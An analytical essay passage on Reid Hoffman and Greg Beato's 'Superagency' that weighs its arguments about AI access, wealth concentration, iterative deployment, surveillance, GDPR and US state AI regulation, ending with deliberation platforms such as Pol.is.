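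Map apps did well in both studies. Only 5 percent of the students would prefer a world without them, and the students still valued them highly when the researchers accounted for other people's use. The navigation app is therefore a good example for Hoffman and Beato, but they cannot assume that other free services resemble it. LinkedIn might be partly a trap, if people keep a profile mainly because their rivals for a job have one. Neither study tested that or measured how much people would want to be paid for their data alone.

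Similar pressure already affects demand for AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured how much parents would pay for AI tools for teenagers' education. Social forces raised the amount by more than 60 percent. When the researchers told parents about possible harms, the parents became more supportive of banning AI in schools but would still pay as much for AI tools for their own children. The later journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, covers about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain.

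Hoffman has described the same pressure on adults and regards it as a reason to adopt AI. In January 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that by the end of the year a software engineer without several AI assistants might be "under-tooled". An engineer can still refuse to use them, but she may lose the job if she does.

### Wealth and access

People could be happy with every deal they made with a company and still dislike how much power it gained. Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski finds Zuboff's account too narrow because private control of data can also threaten equality and self-government. People Matters' review *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* criticizes Hoffman and Beato for offering little analysis of how AI might concentrate wealth and power.

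Hoffman and Beato do at least raise the problem in *Superagency*, where they quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. He observed in *The New Yorker* in 2023 that American output per person had almost doubled since 1980, while the median household's income had lagged far behind. He concluded that the wealth from personal computers and the internet had gone mostly to the top one percent of the top one percent.

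Chiang's figures show that the gains from growth were unequal, but not how much of that inequality was due to computers. Taxes, trade and the decline of unions also affected incomes. His figures also leave out most of the value of free services, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues set out to measure. They cite an estimate that producers keep only 2.2 percent of the total benefit from innovation and consumers get the rest.

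Even if that estimate is right, Chiang's worry remains. A small share of an enormous benefit can make a few owners extremely rich. Someone who gets thousands of dollars' worth of use from a search engine can't pay her rent with that benefit, but the owners can invest their money or spend it on lobbying, so they may gain most of the power even if users get most of the benefit.

Hoffman's answer to inequality is to give billions of people access to AI, which more than a billion already use. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than the average family doctor and costing less than $5 an hour to run. That would matter most to people who cannot see a doctor. But most Americans also got access to computers and the internet, and Chiang was describing what happened to wealth when they did. Wide access can make nearly everyone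 better off without changing who owns the technology.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, go further because they give people some independence from the companies that made them. They would also suit the reader who wants to keep her history on her own device. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Hoffman is wary of powerful open-weight models because someone could adapt one to give advice on making anthrax. This is a serious concern, but it means he relies more on companies to keep access open.

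The companies may not do so. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. The staff are worried about safety and may be right to hold the models back, but Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

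A patient who wants help understanding a scan loses little if an AI laboratory has a better model than hers. The gap matters more where people compete, as in business, research or politics, because an advantage there depends on having something others lack. Developers of open-weight models might not close the gap. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes such models, had almost certainly relied on access to larger ones. If he was right, keeping the strongest models inside a few companies could hold back open-weight models too.

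## Can harms be corrected after release? The argument in AI policy

Hoffman and Beato's fourth premise is that people can correct harms as they appear. It relies on iterative deployment, which OpenAI practises by releasing its models in stages. The opposing idea is the precautionary principle, under which a government restricts a technology until someone shows it is safe. Hoffman and Beato argue for early release mainly from the history of the car.

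### Learning from car crashes

Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025 that iterative deployment had worked well for cars, and that it "didn't mean no regulation". Manufacturers sold cars, the public saw what went wrong, and regulators eventually required seat belts over the industry's objections. He prefers this to writing rules against every imaginable harm.

The safety record largely supports him. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and the figure is now a little over one. Engineers learned to protect people partly by studying crashes, so a government that had banned cars until they were safe might never have lifted the ban.

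But federal rules did not require seat belts in new American cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford launched the Model T. By then well over a million Americans had died on the roads. A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45 percent. Lack of knowledge explains only part of the delay. Carmakers knew about belts for roughly a decade before regulators required them, since Ford offered them as an option in the mid-1950s and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959.

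Early release can therefore show people what is wrong without giving anyone the power or the will to fix it. It also harms people who never chose the risk, such as pedestrians. When Goldman suggested to Hoffman that society might decide how much pain to accept from AI, Hoffman replied that he had never seen humanity make such a decision. He said that companies have a right to offer products and people have a right to adopt them. That is a reasonable answer for drivers, who choose to use the product, but it doesn't address the risk to pedestrians.

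### Harms that are hard to undo

Regulators could learn from car crashes because crashes are easy to see and count. Someone who loses a job offer because of an error in her data may never find out why, so nobody adds her case to the statistics. Some data harms are also permanent. In 2015 the US government's personnel office admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them even if the office improves its security.

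A city can switch off a surveillance system, but by then the police may depend on it, and other agencies may have copies of the records. ICE already had thousands of taxpayers' addresses when a judge halted the arrangement that supplied them. Hoffman and Beato themselves write that people start the process of technological change but "can't fully control it", which makes it harder to rely on correcting mistakes later.

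A milder form of the precautionary principle suits such cases better. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international environmental agreement, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures to prevent it. This principle would hardly have stopped the Model T, but it could justify limiting how long a company keeps face scans, even before anyone has stolen one.

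Hoffman reasons similarly about open-weight models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that publishing ordinary software helps outsiders find and fix its faults. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, brings little of that benefit and risks misuse, so he wants developers to evaluate the danger first. His caution makes sense because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but the same is true of a stolen database.

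The Kirkus Reviews critic complains that Hoffman and Beato oversimplify regulation in their comparisons. They compare rules for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the licensing of doctors and lawyers and to laws against robbery, which reduce muggings without ending them. The critic calls these "vastly different domains" but does not say which differences matter.

One difference is timing. Robbery law mostly punishes people after the harm, whereas licensing stops untrained people from operating on anyone. Licensing is a precautionary rule, and most patients are glad of it. Manas, Hoffman's cancer-drug company, will face another such rule, because American regulators require clinical trials before a company can sell a drug. Hoffman, who has invested in the air-taxi company Joby, is less happy with precautionary rules in aviation. He told the Council on Foreign Relations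 that regulation makes that business slower and more expensive.

### Perfect control

In the annual Isaiah Berlin Lecture, Hoffman described a harm that could be especially hard to reverse. He gave the lecture at Hampstead Synagogue in London on 8 December 2024, according to Wolfson College's *Reid Hoffman, 'Superagency'*. Berlin, an Oxford philosopher, distinguished two ideas of liberty in 1958. As Hoffman explains them, negative liberty is freedom from outside interference, and positive liberty is freedom to do things that help a person fulfil her potential.

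He then imagines a city where cameras everywhere recognise faces, read number plates and monitor behaviour, while sensors track who enters and leaves each building. At best, the traffic lights adapt to the traffic and people wait less. At worst, the city is Orwellian. Hoffman is most interested in a version between the two, in which a blind pensioner can walk home alone at night in a diamond necklace. He calls this a clear triumph of positive liberty, for which the residents give up their privacy and much of their negative liberty.

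Berlin might not have called it a triumph. In his lecture, positive liberty mainly meant being one's own master, so it was about who is in charge. The pensioner has gained safety, but whether she has gained positive liberty in this sense depends on whether she and her neighbours control the cameras. Hoffman's definition obscures this difference between safety and positive liberty, although he repeats Berlin's warning that rulers may coerce people in the name of their better selves.

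Hoffman calls the danger "perfect control", in which machines enforce a rule every time. He says a person would then have neither kind of liberty, because "AI is making all the choices". He imagines automatic fines for jaywalking, noise and dogs off the lead. He expects many people would find such a society absurd or even inhumane, although all these acts may already be illegal.

Enforcement matters so much because it can raise the expected fine for breaking a law even when legislators haven't changed the law. If the fine for jaywalking is *F* and the police catch a jaywalker with probability *p*, the expected fine is *pF* per crossing. With a $100 fine and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, that is ten cents. With cameras that catch every jaywalker, it is $100, a thousand times as much.

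Legislators could lower the fine or add exceptions, but they would struggle to foresee every case in which a sensible police officer would choose not to enforce the law. Perfect control would also make it harder to change bad laws, since people have sometimes ended such laws by openly breaking them.

Hoffman expects this kind of control to come first through contracts. His example is a car that measures the driver's blood alcohol and won't start if she is over the limit. Congress has passed a law that could eventually make such systems compulsory in new cars, but he thinks they may appear earlier in delivery trucks and rental cars, or in exchange for cheaper insurance. The systems could save many lives, but drivers who couldn't afford the ordinary premium would be less free to decline them.

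### The lawyers at Madison Square Garden

Hoffman also gives the real example of MSG Entertainment, which owns the Madison Square Garden arena in New York and uses facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing it. Its system compares visitors' faces with a ban list, and people on the list are refused entry even if they have a valid ticket. In 2022 the company turned away Kelly Conlon, a lawyer who had come with her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall, another of its venues. She said she had never worked on a case against the company.

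The company could have banned the same lawyers in 1990, but its door staff probably wouldn't have recognised them. Facial recognition made a petty rule enforceable, and giving Conlon her own AI would not have offset the company's advantage. A chatbot could have explained the policy and helped her write a complaint, but it couldn't have got her into the show.

Personal AI is more useful to people who already have rights they can enforce. For example, if a city must hear appeals against automatic fines, an AI that drafts appeals for free could make officials more careful, but someone still has to create the right of appeal.

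Illinois has gone further. Since 2008 it has required most companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces, and people can sue companies that don't. The journalist Kashmir Hill has reported that this law is why MSG Entertainment does not use facial recognition to keep lawyers out of its Chicago theatre, though it does at other venues.

Hoffman's lecture ends with a different remedy, which is for people to use AI directly, for instance to tailor a CV or understand a parent's diagnosis. He thinks this will build trust and help them appreciate AI's wider uses in public institutions. But a good experience with a chatbot is no reason to trust whoever runs the cameras at the railway station. If it makes people less wary of those cameras, it could weaken the demand for legal limits.

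### Europe's data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is the best-known attempt to set such limits. It requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data and generally to stick to the purpose for which they collected it. It sets stricter rules for data that identify people by their faces. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces to spot people whom courts had banned from its stores, which is a better reason than MSG Entertainment has for its scans.

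Hoffman dislikes the GDPR. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that by passing it, Europe was in effect telling the AI industry to go elsewhere. He has also told European leaders that if AI is a football match between America and China, the EU is trying to be the referee, and "the referee never wins". Some evidence supports his view. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and that launches of new apps fell by half.

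Those are real losses, though some of the lost apps may have depended on data that their users would rather have kept private. A law like the GDPR would also help guard against the perfect control Hoffman fears. He could consistently want a lighter version, with strict rules on face scans and looser ones on training data, but he did not separate the two in his remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations.

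### Safety plans and audits

Hoffman supports some regulation. He praised President Biden's executive order and told the Council on Foreign Relations that companies should have safety plans and be able to explain which dangers they test for. When Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked him what institutions would spread the benefits of AI, Hoffman suggested auditors like those who check company accounts. Their findings might stay private, but the government could ask to see them.

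He would also rather penalise companies for measured harm than tell them how to prevent it. To keep terrorist videos off social media, for example, a government could charge a platform little or nothing if one person saw such a video, a fee if 10,000 did and a larger fee if 100,000 did. The platform would then work out how to avoid the fees. Governments could also charge companies for every leaked record, provided that someone outside the company could count the leaks.

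California and New York have since passed laws that resemble the first part of his plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

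Both laws require more openness than Hoffman asked for, since the public can read the frameworks. His fees might have more effect than disclosure, because a company could publish an excellent plan and still do harm. The two laws deal mainly with catastrophes, such as an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, so neither would have helped Conlon. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, defends the RAISE Act by arguing that mass-casualty events are too serious to leave to worse laws or no law.

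In *The Future of Work Is Here* (2026), an interview with California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Hoffman repeated the book's argument that competition makes a pause unworkable, citing China. This is a serious objection to a pause in one country but a weak one to limits on surveillance, because stopping a New York arena from scanning lawyers' faces would not make America fall behind China.

### The fight over state laws

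Since 2025, American politicians have argued about whether Congress should override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. One proposal would have blocked them for a decade. The Senate voted 99–1 that year to remove a pause on such laws from a budget bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. President Trump nevertheless called for a single federal standard in November and signed an order in December to pursue one (WLF, 2026).

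In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed a compromise that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, governors asked for federal rules on national risks but still wanted states to keep protecting consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, *'Humans must stay in control'*, 2026). A Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating federal preemption in December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

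Supporters of federal pre-emption say companies cannot cope with fifty sets of state AI rules. Adam Thierer told a House hearing in September 2025 that even Colorado's governor wanted Congress to override his own state's AI law (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that both political parties have good reason to let states protect consumers from large technology companies.

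Hoffman's case for trying products and learning from the results seems to support letting states write their own AI laws, because legislatures can learn from laws in the same way. Colorado's decision to delay its law looks like an example of correction. A single national rule would end most of those experiments. Mistakes in state laws also cost companies money, just as mistakes in AI harm the public.

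Hoffman has been less definite. In October 2025 he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Anthropic had backed SB 53 and opposed pre-emption, and that Hoffman's firm Greylock had invested in it. Hoffman defended Anthropic's approach to safety without endorsing either position.

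The following month, Hoffman discussed new state laws on his podcast Possible, in *How we regulate AI could decide the next century* (2025), along with safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions. In January 2026 he said on Masters of Scale's *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage* that he wanted a safe harbour for AI medical assistants. Asked whether AI was any closer to having its seat belts, he said "Not really", though he thought children might need more protection. He argued that regulators can only begin to decide how many medical errors to accept once people are using the tools.

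By June he was telling Newsom that transparency was "the beginning" of trust. The published summary of their interview says he favours data-driven policy like SB 53, but he does not appear to have said plainly whether Congress should override such laws.

He has said less about government surveillance. He told Masters of Scale that ICE was terrorising some American cities, but he was talking about violence rather than its databases. Anthropic tested how far a company can restrain a government by itself. Amodei (2026) stresses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had worked willingly with the military and intelligence agencies. But it refused to let them use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

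Anthropic lost its contract over the refusal, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). The computer scientist David Bader told The Hill that AI had made it trivial to build profiles of millions of Americans and that the law had not caught up. Anthropic's stand was brave, but a government can look for another supplier when one refuses, whereas a law could bind the government itself.

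### The book's place in the debate

*Superagency* has had little visible influence on this debate. No law, hearing or official document appears to draw on it. The closest link is testimony to Congress by Turner Lee (2025), of the Brookings Institution, who cites "Superagency in the Workplace", a report by the consultancy McKinsey that borrows Hoffman's word. She uses the report to support a point about what AI can do for people, not about regulation.

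Others make similar arguments without relying on *Superagency*. The International Center for Law & Economics told the White House that regulation should correct demonstrated market failures and that AI rules should expire unless lawmakers renew them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, trace the case for "permissionless innovation" in AI to libertarians such as Thierer, who was using the phrase a decade before the book appeared. They expect AI to be even harder to regulate well than earlier technologies.

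### Letting the public decide

Beato's more distinctive idea is that people might set the rules together through platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, which let large groups compare opinions. He told Keen On America that individual agency is a starting point, and that these platforms offer a better picture of the future than *1984* does. On Pol.is, people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which removes much of the incentive to pick fights.

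The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, so a statement with moderate support in every group can score higher than one with strong support in only one. For example, a statement backed by 60 percent of each of two groups scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while one backed by 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

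Taiwan used Pol.is in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, and the government later adopted several of the points people agreed on. A city could use it before installing cameras to ask residents which offences the cameras should ignore and how long the police may keep the recordings. This would come closer to Isaiah Berlin's idea of positive liberty than giving each resident a chatbot would. The organisers would need to protect the votes, which record people's political opinions, and the council would have to turn the results into binding rules.
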